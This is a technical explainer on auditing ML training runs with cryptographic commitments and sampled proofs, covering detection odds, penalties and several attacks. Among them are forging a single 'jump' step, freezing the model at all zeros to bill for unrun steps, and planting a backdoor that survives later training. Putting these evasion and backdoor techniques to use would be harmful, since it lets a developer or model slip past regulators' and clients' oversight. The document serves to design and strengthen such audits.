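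Polynomial commitments would make a weighted sum safe to use. The trainer first commits to all the weights with one short value. The verifier then picks a random number that determines the coefficients, and the trainer proves what the weighted sum is. Since the coefficients come after the commitment, the trainer can no longer choose weights to fit them. Again, though, the trainer would have to commit this way at every step, and each commitment takes far more computation than an ordinary hash.

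### Storing states or recomputing them

The choice of checkpoint interval described for VeriML arises in any sampled proof. With a checkpoint every m steps in a run of N steps, B bytes per state and c challenges, the trainer needs approximately:

storage = B·N/m

recomputation = c·m/2 steps

Multiplying the storage by the recomputation gives B·N·c/2, which does not depend on m, so halving the storage doubles the recomputation. With K = N/m checkpoints, the recomputation is c/(2K) of the original run.

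Suppose the billion-weight model trains for 100,000 steps of two seconds each, about 56 hours, and the verifier challenges 50 steps.

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage | Steps to recompute | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 12 TB | 2,500 | 1.4 hours |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.2 TB | 25,000 | 14 hours |

The true figures are slightly lower, because one re-run can answer two challenges that fall between the same checkpoints. For the same reason, the trainer never has to recompute more than the whole run. Each re-run starts from its own checkpoint, so a trainer with enough hardware can work on several intervals at once. The trainer must keep the dataset and the checkpoints until the verifier has finished.

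Zhao and colleagues count only the weights in VeriML's checkpoints, which is a third of what a trainer using AdamW has to store.

### What even a perfect commitment leaves open

A commitment fixes the bytes of a dataset, but it doesn't show where the data came from or whether the labels are correct. Akgül and colleagues commit to a manifest that records the data's source, preprocessing and licence, along with counters that limit how much of each kind of data the trainer may use in one pass. The trainer can't change this description later, but it may have been false from the start. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit does not protect against poisoned data, which is data manipulated to corrupt the model. They also note that an auditor needs separate evidence that the input data are valid and that the developer processed them correctly.

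A trainer can prove some facts about committed data without revealing the data. In one ZKAudit experiment, the trainer proves how similar its training images are to a copyright holder's image. This audit cost $108 for a set of 1,020 flower images. It covers only the committed images, so it cannot detect others that the trainer used elsewhere.

A commitment also does not rule out other training runs. A developer can train a second model without committing to anything. To discover this, the verifier would need evidence from outside the transcript, such as monitoring of the computing cluster's network traffic. A secret run can even supply the starting weights for a declared run, unless the verifier checks the declared run's first state.

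Someone who steals a complete transcript can present it as their own, because a transcript doesn't identify who produced it. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) recommends timestamped commitments, which show who committed first. They stop a thief from submitting the victim's proof unchanged or ending a forged run with the victim's exact final weights, but only if the victim committed before the thief did.

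Finally, the developer may deploy a different model from the one at the end of the transcript. It could keep training after the last committed state, or show the regulator one model and serve customers another. In ZKAudit, the trainer hashes the weights again inside every later audit proof, which ties that audit to the trained model. Customers would need a similar check on the answers they receive. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the company running the model commits to a record of the computation behind an answer and then responds to a random challenge about it. If the model in that check has the same commitment as the training run's final state, the customer can link the answer to that run.

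## How many steps must be checked to catch skipped work?

Suppose a trainer commits to N steps, of which b are bad, so the bad fraction is f = b/N. The verifier samples k different steps at random. If the proof of a bad step always fails, the trainer escapes detection only when all k sampled steps are good.

The first draw lands on a good step with probability (N − b)/N. That leaves N − 1 steps, of which N − b − 1 are good, so the second draw is good with probability (N − b − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying the k factors gives the chance of missing every bad step:

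miss = (N − b)/N × (N − b − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − b − k + 1)/(N − k + 1)

For VeriML, Zhao and colleagues write the chance that a random sample of k steps misses every bad one as a ratio of binomial coefficients: the number of ways to pick k good steps divided by the number of ways to pick any k steps. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) apply the same formula to replay in *ReplayAudit* and find that, in a run of 200 steps, ten checks catch the cheat 5% of the time if one step is bad, 23% if five are bad and 41% if ten are.

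In a long run, taking out a few steps hardly changes the proportions, so every factor is close to 1 − f and

miss ≈ (1 − f)^k

The exact value is never higher than the approximation, because the later factors are all slightly smaller than the first. In the earlier ten-step example, with five bad steps and two draws, the approximation gives 1/4 and the exact value is 2/9.

If the verifier accepts a chance δ of a miss, it needs (1 − f)^k to be no larger than δ. Taking logarithms gives

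k = ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − f), rounded up.

For f = 10% and δ = 1%, this is 4.605/0.1054 = 43.7, so the verifier needs 44 checks.

| Bad fraction f | Checks for 95% detection | For 99% | For 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 30% | 9 | 13 | 20 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |

In the top row, the provider bills for 10,000 steps after running 1,000, and two checks catch it with 99% probability. When the skipped fraction f is small, 99% detection takes roughly 4.6/f checks, so catching a provider that skips a tenth as many steps takes ten times as many checks. Raising the detection probability from 99% to 99.9% takes only 50% more checks.

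The verifier doesn't know f, the fraction of steps skipped, so it has to choose how much skipped work to tolerate. A trainer who skipped 10% of the steps would have less than a 1% chance of passing 44 random checks. This doesn't mean that a trainer who passes is 99% likely to be honest, because that probability also depends on how many trainers cheat. If 99 out of 100 trainers skipped 10% of the steps, about half of those who passed would be cheats.

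In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on small neural networks. They faked the last part of some training runs, then re-ran ten random segments of each. The formula predicts that at most 35% of the fakes pass when 10% of the run is fake, and at most 3% when 30% is. They measured pass rates of 31–49% and 2–4%, depending on the type of network.

The 49% comes from one group of 45 runs, of which 22 passed. In 21 of those, the ten draws missed the fake part. This should have happened in 30% of the runs and happened in 47%, which is unlucky but not very surprising in one of nine comparisons. In the other run that passed, the verifier drew a bad segment, but the trainer had computed 35 of the segment's 50 steps, and the remaining error was within the tolerance that SciCheck allows for rounding. A proof that requires the exact end state would have rejected that segment.

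### Why the length of the run hardly matters

The formula for the number of checks, k, doesn't contain the total number of steps, N. Similarly, a poll of 1,000 people is about as informative for a large country as for a small one. The formula greatly overestimates the number of checks needed for 99% detection only when the verifier has to sample a large part of the run.

| Bad fraction f | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 | Formula |
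|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| 10% | 43 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| 1% | 368 | 448 | 459 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 990 | 3,689 | 4,593 | 4,603 |

The share of steps that must be checked therefore falls as runs get longer. Forty-four steps are 0.44% of a run of 10,000 steps and 0.0044% of a run of a million. The same sample size is enough only if the number of bad steps grows in proportion to the run, as it does when a provider skips a fixed share of the work. A single forged step gets harder to find as the run gets longer.

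### VeriML's sample sizes

In VeriML's example, a server claims 100,000 iterations but runs only 70,000, so f is 30%. VeriML states that the client needs 10 checks to detect this with more than 95% probability and 14 for more than 99%. The formula gives 9 and 13, since the chance of missing the skipped work is 0.7^9, or 4.0%, with 9 checks and 0.7^13, or 0.97%, with 13. VeriML's figures are each one higher than necessary, so they still meet both targets.

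Whether the generally advised 10 to 15 checks are enough depends heavily on how much work the server skips. With 15 checks, a server that skips 10% of the work escapes detection 21% of the time, and one that skips 5% escapes 46% of the time.

VeriML's formal definition of soundness is far stricter than these numbers. It requires the probability of accepting a server that departs from the protocol to be below 2^−l, the same limit as for a single fake identifier (about one in 4.3 billion with 32-bit numbers). A server that skips 30% of the work has a 0.68% chance of passing 14 checks, about 29 million times the limit. The definition also covers a server that fakes only one of 100,000 iterations, which 14 checks would almost always miss. The limit makes sense for checking one iteration, but sampling cannot achieve it for a whole run.

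A cheat can pass in two ways. Either the sample misses every bad step, which has probability p, or it contains at least one bad step and the check wrongly accepts all the bad steps it contains. If a bad step passes its check with probability at most ε, then

soundness error ≤ p + (1 − p)·ε

Zhao and colleagues arrive at nearly the same bound, p + (1 − p)/(2^l − 1). They derive it from a sum that omits the number of ways to choose the bad iterations in the sample, but the final bound is still correct. With 14 checks and 32-bit inputs, the first term is 0.0068 and the second is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Liu and Sharma compare random values in a finished model with the recorded ones, and their bound also combines a sampling term, which shrinks with each extra value, and a negligible cryptographic term.

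Stronger cryptography would therefore barely change the total, which only more samples can reduce. But this assumes ε is tiny, and the attack on VeriML's weighted-sum identifier raises ε to nearly 1.

### When some steps are worth more to a cheat

A trainer can also save money inside a step, for example by using only half of each batch. This saves about half the cost of the run but makes every step bad, so a single check exposes it. Skipping half of the steps saves just as much but makes only half of them bad (f = 50%). If all steps cost the same, saving a given share of the cost requires making at least that share of the steps bad.

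Some steps may take more compute than others, for instance because their batches contain much longer texts. Suppose a run has 900 ordinary steps and 100 long ones that each take nine times as much compute. A trainer who skips only the long steps saves half the run's compute with f = 10%, and the verifier needs about 43 uniform checks for a 99% chance of catching this. If the verifier instead picks steps in proportion to their compute, each check has a 50% chance of landing on a long step, and seven checks are enough.

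*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a similar option in a scheme for verifying training that protects the privacy of individual records. Each step t has its own secret probability p(t) of being checked. The verifier can raise p(t) in the phases where cheating would gain the most and lower it elsewhere, keeping the expected number of checks the same. The chance that no bad step is checked is then the product of 1 − p(t) over all bad steps.

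Picking steps that look suspicious is less reliable than uniform sampling for catching skipped work. Xia and colleagues rank steps by how unusual their reported loss (the model's error) and weight change are, and take most of the sample from the top 15%. They tested this on a 100-step run with five bad steps, where uniform sampling needs 37 checks for a 90% chance of detection. When the bad steps used four times the agreed learning rate, two of the five ranked in the top 15% and 12 checks were enough. When the trainer had skipped the updates, none of the five ranked there and the verifier needed 46 checks. Xia and colleagues calculated these sample sizes knowing which steps were bad, which a real verifier would not know. The trainer also supplies the numbers used for the ranking and can make them look ordinary.

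### When a penalty is enough

Against a trainer who only wants to save money, the verifier doesn't need 99% detection. It just has to make cheating unprofitable.

Let C be the cost of the full run and P the amount the trainer loses if the verifier catches it. Skipping a share f of the steps saves fC. The verifier catches the trainer with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k, which is close to k·f as long as k·f is well below 1. The expected loss is then about k·f·P, so cheating doesn't pay if

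k·f·P > f·C, or P > C/k

The share of work skipped, f, cancels out because skipping less work reduces the trainer's gain and its risk of being caught in the same proportion. If a run costs $1 million and the verifier checks 50 steps, a penalty a little over $20,000 deters a trainer from skipping a handful of steps.

For larger f, the chance of detection can't keep growing in proportion, since it can never exceed 100%. The savings do keep growing, and the necessary penalty grows with them:

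| Share skipped | Money saved | Chance of detection | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100 | 0.5% | $20,049 |
| 1% | $10,000 | 39.5% | $25,317 |
| 10% | $100,000 | 99.5% | $100,518 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | 100% | $1,000,000 |

A penalty of C/k would therefore deter the trainer from skipping a few steps but leave skipping many steps profitable. A penalty above C deters skipping any number of steps, because even one check catches the trainer with probability f.

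A client can impose such a penalty by not paying, since the price of a job, R, normally exceeds its cost to the provider, C. An honest provider earns R − C. A provider that skips a share f of the work earns (1 − f)^k·R − (1 − f)·C on average. With a single check (k = 1), this equals (1 − f)·(R − C), which is always less than the honest profit. If the price is $1.1 million and the cost is $1 million, honest work earns $100,000 and skipping half of it earns $50,000 on average. In theory, one random check is enough to deter a provider that cares only about its average payoff.

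When trainers race for a single reward, cheating becomes more attractive because a trainer who skips work finishes earlier and is more likely to win. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024, a different team from VeriML's) studies this case. In its scheme, the number of stages the verifier re-runs grows with the logarithm of the number of epochs, or stays constant if trainers put down a deposit comparable to the reward.

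*OVIG* adds two further quantities: the chance η that the audit rejects an honest provider by mistake, and the private benefit V that a cheat gains if it succeeds. If p is the chance of detection, R the payment and L the deposit the provider forfeits, honesty pays better when

(p − η)·(R + L) > money saved + (1 − p)·V

An honest trainer also faces a risk η of rejection, so only the extra risk from cheating is a deterrent. The value of successful cheating, V, matters most when detection is unlikely. Suppose a trainer forges one step out of 10,000, and the verifier makes 50 checks and never rejects honest work. The chance of detection is 0.5%, so the amount the trainer loses if caught, R + L, has to be about 199 times V to deter cheating. If a hidden change to the model is worth $1 million to the trainer, the trainer must stand to lose about $200 million.

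### Where deterrence fails

The calculation assumes that the verifier can collect the penalty. A provider can't pay more than it has, which limits the penalty unless the law adds other punishments. Zhao, Chen and colleagues note that an infinite penalty would make the problem trivial, but the trainer would have to deposit an infinite sum in advance.

It also assumes that the trainer cares only about the average result. A provider close to bankruptcy may take a gamble that loses money on average. A developer hiding training from a regulator may value the hidden model more than any fine.

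The verifier also needs a reason to check. If penalties work and nobody cheats, a verifier who has to pay for checking is better off reporting "pass" without looking. But once trainers know this, cheating becomes profitable again. Zhao, Chen and colleagues call this the Verifier's Dilemma. They prove that if verifiers report only success or failure and checking costs anything, no stable arrangement exists in which trainer and verifier are both always honest. They propose planting harmless deviations in the record and paying verifiers for finding them.

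The dilemma is weaker for a sampled proof because the trainer does most of the computation. VeriML's client can check a proof in about 6 milliseconds to 1.2 seconds, and a client who would otherwise pay for skipped work has a reason to check.

### Repeated audits

A second audit of the same transcript, with new random draws, multiplies the chances of a miss:

(1 − f)^k₁ × (1 − f)^k₂ = (1 − f)^(k₁ + k₂)

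Two audits of 22 steps are therefore as good as one audit of 44. A verifier can start with a small audit and check more steps later if it becomes suspicious, provided the trainer still has the data and checkpoints.

The chance of catching a provider also grows with the number of jobs in which it skips work. If a provider skips 10% of the steps in every job and each client checks five random steps, it has a 59% chance of escaping detection in any one job, but a 0.5% chance of escaping in ten jobs out of ten. If it cheats in only one of the ten, its chance of escaping is still 59%.

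Letting a rejected trainer try again makes skipped work more likely to go uncaught. With 10 checks, a trainer who skips 10% of the work has about a 35% chance of passing one audit and a 72% chance of passing at least one of three. A failed audit must therefore have a consequence. In SciCheck, a rejected scientist may submit a new run, but a public ledger records every attempt.

Spreading one audit over the course of training is risky because the trainer may be able to tell when the checks are over. In Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, the trainer commits at the end of each epoch and then learns which segments of that epoch it must keep for checking. If it knows that there are ten draws in total, it can fake the rest of the run after the tenth with no risk of being caught. On average, one eleventh of the run (about 9%) comes after the last of ten random draws.

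One suggestion is to decide separately for each segment, with a fixed probability, whether to check it, so that past choices can't be used to predict future ones. The number of checks then varies from run to run, which slightly raises the chance of missing the skipped work. If 10% of segments contain skipped work (f = 10%), that chance is about 1.2% with an average of 44 checks, compared with 1.0% with exactly 44.

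### Proving several steps in a row

The verifier could also ask for proofs of intervals, each covering s consecutive steps. An interval fails if any of its steps is bad, so the chance of catching skipped work depends on where the bad steps are.

A run of 10,000 steps, 1,000 of them bad, can be divided into 1,000 intervals of ten steps. If every interval contains one bad step, checking any one interval catches the trainer. If the bad steps form one block, they fill only 100 intervals, and the verifier must check 43 random intervals for a 99% chance of catching the trainer. The trainer then has to prove 430 steps, compared with 44 if the verifier samples single steps. A trainer that stops early produces such a block, so the verifier has to plan for this case.

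Replay checks some of these extra steps without additional computation. In ReplayAudit, the verifier has to re-run the steps between the last checkpoint and the challenged step anyway, and it can detect a bad step among them. Xia and colleagues warn that a verifier that checks only single steps should not be credited with these detections. In a sampled proof, the trainer re-runs the intermediate steps privately, so the verifier learns nothing about them.

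Intervals do reduce the hashing needed for the commitment, because the trainer only has to hash the states at their ends. For the billion-weight model in the earlier example, ten-step intervals would cut the hashing from 6 gigabytes per second to 0.6. The proof also covers only two full states, however many steps lie between them. If hashing makes up most of the proof, proving ten steps may take little more work than proving one.

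*OVIG*, which uses replay, reports that intervals of 2,000 steps reduce storage and data transfer by a factor of 1,996 compared with intervals of one step. But a run of 10,000 steps has only five such intervals, and if sampled proofs were used instead, the trainer would have to prove 2,000 steps to answer a single challenge.

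## Why is a single forged step so hard to catch?

When only one of N steps is bad, a random sample of k steps misses it with probability (N − k)/N and catches it with probability k/N. A verifier who checks 459 of 100,000 steps has a 99% chance of catching a trainer who skipped 1% of all steps, but less than a 0.5% chance of catching one who forged a single step.

| Checks in 100,000 steps | Chance of catching 1,000 bad steps | Chance of catching one bad step |
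|---|---|---|
| 44 | 36% | 0.04% |
| 459 | 99% | 0.46% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 10% |
| 99,000 | 100% | 99% |

At 99,000 checks, the trainer may as well prove the whole run.

A single forged step is hard to catch because the trainer can follow the rules again from the false state onwards, leaving only one invalid step to find. In the ten-step example, the weight after step 3 should be 5. If the trainer records 13 instead and then trains honestly, the later weights become 8, 8, 6, 3.5, 4.25 and 5.125. All of them differ from the honest run, but each follows correctly from the one before, so only a check of step 3 would fail. Xia and colleagues note the same problem for replay, where a verifier who tests single steps can reject only the step that introduced the false state.

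If the trainer had changed that one weight and left the rest of the transcript alone, step 4 would also have been bad. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes the same effect in proofs of inference, the computation that produces a model's answers. Its system divides the computation into chunks, commits to the values passed between them and proves a few chunks at random. One forged value makes the chunks on both sides of it invalid, unless the cheat recomputes everything after it. In the paper's largest test, on Llama-2-70B, the system samples three of 161 chunks, so it finds a single bad one with probability 3/161, or 1.9%.

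A company that cheats the same way on many answers gives auditors a new chance to catch it each time, and Lim and Yong calculate that 160 audits would have a 95% chance of catching it. But a developer may need to forge only one step of one training run.

### What one jump can do

A jump is a bad step whose recorded end state the trainer chose freely. The trainer could secretly train a second model on undeclared data for as long as it likes, then record the result as the outcome of one ordinary step. The declared run would still have the agreed batches and number of steps.

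Later training can weaken the effect of a jump. In the ten-step example, the false weight was 8 too high at first and 0.125 too high at the end, because every step halves the error. The effect fades less predictably in large models, but a forger generally has reason to jump late.

A forged step can have a lasting effect if it plants a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how to add a small circuit to any neural network that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature. The network behaves as before on ordinary inputs, but whoever holds the signing key can slightly alter an input to get any output they want. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find this backdoor just by querying the model, so a good test score is no evidence against it. Someone who inspects the weights might find it, but a zero-knowledge proof hides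 the weights from the verifier.

The paper also argues that most natural versions of this backdoor survive further training, because ordinary training data contain no signed inputs and so do not affect the circuit. A trainer could therefore plant one early and train honestly afterward. The trainer would have to fit the circuit into the agreed network design, for example by overwriting some existing units, because the proof also checks the design.

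A thief can use a jump to claim a stolen model. But the thief needs a long transcript to make the claim plausible, and computing all the other steps honestly could take as much computation as training a new model. Similarly, the server that Zhao and colleagues consider cheats only for profit, so it has little reason to forge one step if it must compute all the others.

### Can a jump also save work?

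The previous section assumed that a valid step takes the trainer a full step's work. That assumption fails if the trainer can jump to a state from which valid steps take almost no work. The following analysis is original and unpublished, except where it cites a source.

#### The all-zero model

Take a model with two weights that predicts p = w₂·w₁·x. For half the squared error, the gradients are

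gradient for w₁ = (p − y)·w₂·x

gradient for w₂ = (p − y)·w₁·x

If both weights are 0, both gradients are 0 for any batch. The correct next state is then the same as the old one, and the trainer knows this without running the model. This also holds for larger networks that have no bias terms (constants added to a unit's input) and whose units output 0 for an input of 0. Many current language models have no bias terms.

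Suppose a provider bills for 10,000 steps but wants to run only 1,000. It trains honestly for 1,000 steps, jumps to the all-zero model, stays there for 8,998 steps, and uses the last step to jump back to the model it trained. Only the two jumps are invalid steps. If the provider instead invented entries for the 9,000 missing steps, two random checks would catch it with 99% probability. With the all-zero model, 44 checks catch it with 0.9% probability, and reaching 99% takes 9,000 checks.

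The penalty needed to deter cheating rises accordingly. With 50 checks on a $1 million run, a provider that forges a single step saves $900,000 at a 1% risk of being caught, so the penalty has to be about $90 million. If the provider invented the missing entries instead, a penalty of about $900,000 would be enough. A provider that cheats only for profit therefore has a reason to forge individual steps.

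A prover needs to forge only one step if further training cannot change the delivered model's weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* constructs such networks, whose gradient is zero for any loss function. They would be hard to fit into an architecture that the verifier has fixed in advance.

The verifier can rule out the all-zero model by requiring the proof to show, for instance, that the gradient is not zero. Since the provider spends 90% of the run in that state, a few checks would then expose it. But the provider could instead train a small part of the network and set all other weights to zero. Those weights stay at zero, and the small part learns as a separate model would. If the small part is a tenth as wide as the full network, it has roughly 1% of the weights and needs roughly 1% of the computation, yet every step is valid for the full network and has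 a nonzero gradient.

The verifier could demand that most weights change at every step, but the provider could then fill the network with identical copies of a few units. Unless the training method treats units differently at random, the copies receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the provider can compute each update once and reuse it for every copy. VeriML's assumption that no shortcut beats the training algorithm may be true for typical weights, but not for weights that the provider is free to choose.

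#### Updates that round to zero

Computers store weights with limited precision, so a small enough update leaves a weight unchanged. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps about eight significant binary digits, so an update of 0.0001 disappears when the weight is larger than about 0.03. Trainers commonly avoid this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights, where the same update disappears only when the weight is larger than about 2,000. No useful model has weights that large, but a trainer might switch to them temporarily, as with the all-zero model.

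The attack saves little work if the optimizer uses momentum. The weights don't change, but the running total of gradients changes with every batch. The trainer has to commit to that total, so it has to compute the gradients. The attack therefore works only against plain gradient descent, where the weights are the only part of the state that depends on the batch.

#### Segments of an earlier run

A provider could also reuse honest work. Suppose it has the transcript of an earlier run of 100,000 steps on the same dataset, and a new client asks for the same training from different starting weights. The provider records the new starting weights, claims that the first step led from them to the second state of the old run, and copies the rest, so only the first step is forged.

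Copying steps from an old run works only if the old batches are also the correct batches for the new run. If the client supplies a fresh random seed for the data order, as in VeriML, practically every copied step has the wrong batch, and one or two checks are enough to catch the provider.

| Feature of the training | All-zero model | Updates that round to zero | Segments of an earlier run |
|---|---|---|---|
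| Weight decay (shrinking every weight slightly at each step) | No effect, because zero stays zero | May move the weights, but the trainer can calculate this cheaply | No effect if both runs use the same decay |
| Momentum | No effect, because the jump can set it to zero | Removes most of the savings | No effect, because the jump copies it from the old run |
| Fresh seed for the batches | No effect | No effect if the updates are too small for every batch | Makes almost every copied step bad |

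Weight decay changes the nonzero weights in a frozen model. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step multiplies the weights by 0.99999. This takes one multiplication per weight, while a normal step uses every weight for every token in the batch.

### Why probabilistically checkable proofs don't have this problem

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is a proof written so that a verifier can check it by reading only a few random places. If the statement is false, the verifier will probably find an error, however small the original mistake was. By the PCP theorem, proved in the 1990s, every statement with an ordinary proof that a computer can check efficiently also has a PCP.

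The format relies on polynomials to spread each error over many places. For example, the polynomial x + 2 gives the list 2, 3, 4 at x = 0, 1 and 2, and its values at further points extend the list. If someone changes the 3 to a 5, the polynomial through the three numbers becomes 2 + 5x − 2x².

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original list, extended | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
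| Changed list, extended | 2 | 5 | 4 | −1 | −10 | −23 | −40 |

The original lists differ in one of their three places. The extended lists agree only at x = 0 and x = 2, however long they get. In general, two different polynomials, each defined by N points, agree in at most N − 1 places, so lists of length 4N differ in more than three quarters of their places.

Extending the transcript in this way would not be enough. The verifier has no honest transcript to compare it with, and a forger could extend the forged one just as correctly. The proof also has to encode the training rule. Let D(x) be a polynomial that gives the difference between the recorded result of step x and the correct one. An honest run has D(x) = 0 for every step from 0 to N − 1, which is true exactly when D is a multiple of

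Z(x) = x·(x − 1)·(x − 2)·…·(x − N + 1)

The trainer therefore supplies a polynomial Q and claims that D = Q·Z. The verifier tests this equation at one random point from a very large range. If even one step is bad, no polynomial Q makes the two sides equal, so the test fails at almost every point.

The SNARKs in VeriML use the same divisibility test, but only for the multiplications within one iteration. A false multiplication in a challenged step will almost certainly make the proof fail, but a false step that isn't challenged has no effect on any proof. Lim and Yong say the same of their inference records, which have no error-correcting encoding.

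To get this protection for the whole run, the trainer would have to encode every multiplication of every step in the polynomials. That would be a full proof of training, with the thousandfold overhead mentioned earlier. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* attributes the overhead to the computationally heavy cryptographic operations that SNARKs add to every elementary operation. At that rate, encoding a run of 100,000 steps would take as much work as 100 million ordinary steps.

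### Do local checks give global assurance?

Peigné and colleagues cite the PCP theorem to support their proposal for verifying frontier training runs. They write that random checks of local "snapshots" imply that the whole computation is verifiable, and say they extend this framework to AI training.

The theorem doesn't support the protocol in this way, because it applies to proofs in the special format, while the trainer commits to hashes of the ordinary values. The proof of a challenged step does use an error-spreading encoding internally, but that encoding covers only the computation that the proof checks.

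They also argue that the steps form a chain from the initial weights to the final ones, because each proof links the committed weights before a step to those after it. This is an argument by induction, so it requires a proof of every step, but the protocol proves only a random sample of them.

The paper's appendix calls the scheme "detection-grade" and says that k checks in a run of T steps catch a single targeted bad step with a probability of about k/T. With 1,000 checks, the chance of missing every bad step is 0.0043% if 1% of the steps are bad, but 99.9% if there is only one bad step in a million.

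The same limit appears inside each step, because the proofs check only a random sample of the entries in each large matrix product. Checking 4,605 entries is nearly certain to detect an error that affects at least 1% of the matrix. But one of the matrices in the paper's example has about 34 million entries, and a single wrong entry would go undetected 99.99% of the time. This matters little if a forger jumps to an entirely different model, but it could matter if the forger needs to change very few numbers.

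Peigné and colleagues estimate that it is easier to catch a developer who hides training data from a regulator. They calculate that if a developer uses ten times the declared data, 90% of the checks fail, so two checks catch it with 99% probability. This assumes that the extra data went into the recorded steps. If the developer trains on the extra data elsewhere and jumps to the result in one recorded step, only that step is bad. Peigné and colleagues' network monitors would reveal the secret training only if they also covered the computers where it took place.

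### Would trace separation help?

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* keeps samples small in a different way. It relies on the observation that two neural networks which give clearly different answers also differ in many of their internal values.

The company running the model commits to a trace, the list of outputs of all the model's neurons for one question. The verifier picks a random neuron in the last layer and recomputes its value from the neurons that feed into it, using the committed weights of the correct model. It then picks one of those input neurons at random and repeats the check, continuing back to the first layer, so the checked neurons form a path through every layer. The authors first considered checking isolated neurons, but found that the traces of two models typically differed only in the late layers, so many checks would have fallen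 in earlier layers and found nothing wrong.

The trace-separation condition says that if two models' outputs differ by at least a certain amount, their traces also differ by at least a certain amount, except with a small probability ε_sep. If the path test accepts such a different trace with probability at most ε_tst, a company that runs the wrong model and commits to its actual trace passes with probability at most

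ε_sep + ε_tst

The experiments tested the condition on image classifiers and Llama-2-7B. In one, a dog-cat classifier and a dog-squirrel classifier both processed 3,522 pictures of dogs, and their internal values differed measurably. Three methods of forging a trace for a wrong answer also failed in millions of tested paths.

This guarantee applies when a company substitutes another model, but not when it forges the trace arbitrarily. If the company changes one neuron in a layer of N, a random path reaches that neuron with probability 1/N. The paper leaves security against arbitrary forgery as an open problem for language models. It covers only inference and says that slower proofs are acceptable for training because training happens less often.

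The condition doesn't carry over to a jump in training, because the verifier doesn't know the honest states and can only test whether each step follows the rule. It therefore can't use the separation between the two transcripts, even though nearly every state after the jump differs from the corresponding state of an honest run. In the inference protocol, another model's trace fails in many places because the verifier tests every neuron against the correct weights. The training equivalent is a trainer that uses the wrong learning rate throughout, which a single check would catch. A jump followed by honest training breaks the rule at only one step, so it is more like the change to a single neuron.

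The path test doesn't help directly either. A transcript of whole states has only one path from the last state to the first, and it goes through every step, so testing it would mean proving the entire run.

### Remedies

#### A cheap check on every step

The trainer could prove for every step that the weights moved no further than a normal update can move them. This would prevent large jumps, though it would not catch a forger outright. Suppose no honest step moves any weight by more than 0.0003, and the forger needs to move the weights by 0.03. The forger then has to spread the change over at least 100 forged steps. With 459 full proofs in a run of 100,000 steps, the chance of detection rises from 0.46% for one forged step to about 37% for 100, and to 99% for 1,000.

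The verifier can test the bound on a few random weights, as Liu and Sharma do with the values of a finished model, so the trainer doesn't have to prove it for all of them. If the verifier picks ten random weights per step after the trainer has committed, a jump that moves half of the weights too far has about a 0.1% chance of going undetected.

For 100,000 steps, this means opening a million weights, each before and after its step. Peigné and colleagues estimate that opening one value takes about 1,500 constraints, or 3 billion for all two million openings. They estimate that proving a single step of a model with 405 billion weights takes 26 trillion. However, the trainer would have to build a Merkle tree over the individual weights at every step, using a hash function that suits the proofs. Combining this check with sampled proofs is an untested suggestion.

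It would also miss forgeries that look like normal updates, such as a single secret training step on questions from a public test. A backdoor that changes only 0.01% of the weights would escape ten random openings 99.9% of the time.

#### More checks on large updates

A jump to a different model should stand out as an unusually large update, so the verifier could always check the largest updates. The ranking by Xia and colleagues described earlier is similar, but it uses numbers that the trainer reports and can smooth.

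The ranking would be more reliable if the trainer had to prove the size of each update from the committed states. In a run of 100,000 steps, checking the 1,000 largest updates would then catch a single forged jump as long as no more than 999 honest updates were larger. The forger could still keep each jump below that size, but would need more bad steps.

SciCheck, by Nguyen and colleagues, also combines a broad check with a sample, applying statistical tests to the submitted results and re-running random segments. It needs the re-runs because the tests alone cannot show that anyone did the computation. A forged step would pass both checks if it left the statistics normal and fell outside the re-run segments.

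#### Proving every step of a critical phase

The verifier could demand a proof of every step in the phases where a forgery would do the most harm, such as the last 1,000 steps or a final round of safety training. Akgül and colleagues describe a way to prove every step of fine-tuning. The trainer proves each step, merges the proofs from each epoch into one certificate, and then merges the certificates into a single short proof.

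This makes a forged step in the proved phase almost impossible. But the trainer knows in advance where that phase begins and can forge the step just before it. The remedy therefore works best when the proved phase is long enough to undo whatever that forged step introduced. That may be realistic for some unwanted behaviour, but not for a backdoor that survives further training.

Peigné and colleagues mention an extension of their protocol that would remove the k/T limit by requiring the trainer to prove every step of the run. Each proof would still check only a sample of the numbers within its step.

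## Who chooses the challenged steps, and when?

All the detection probabilities above assume that the trainer can't foresee the sample. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a trainer who could foresee it would run only the sampled steps. A trainer who learns only that the last 1,000 steps won't be drawn can still skip a tenth of the work without any risk.

The trainer could also cheat if it could change the transcript after seeing the challenge, because it could then repair only the sampled steps. The challenge therefore has to stay unpredictable until the transcript is fixed. It can come from a live verifier, a public source of random numbers, or a hash of the commitment.

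### A live verifier

In VeriML, the client picks the iterations after receiving the server's identifiers. This is enough when the client is the only one who needs convincing. Anyone else has to trust that the client chose the iterations at random and didn't agree on them with the server beforehand.

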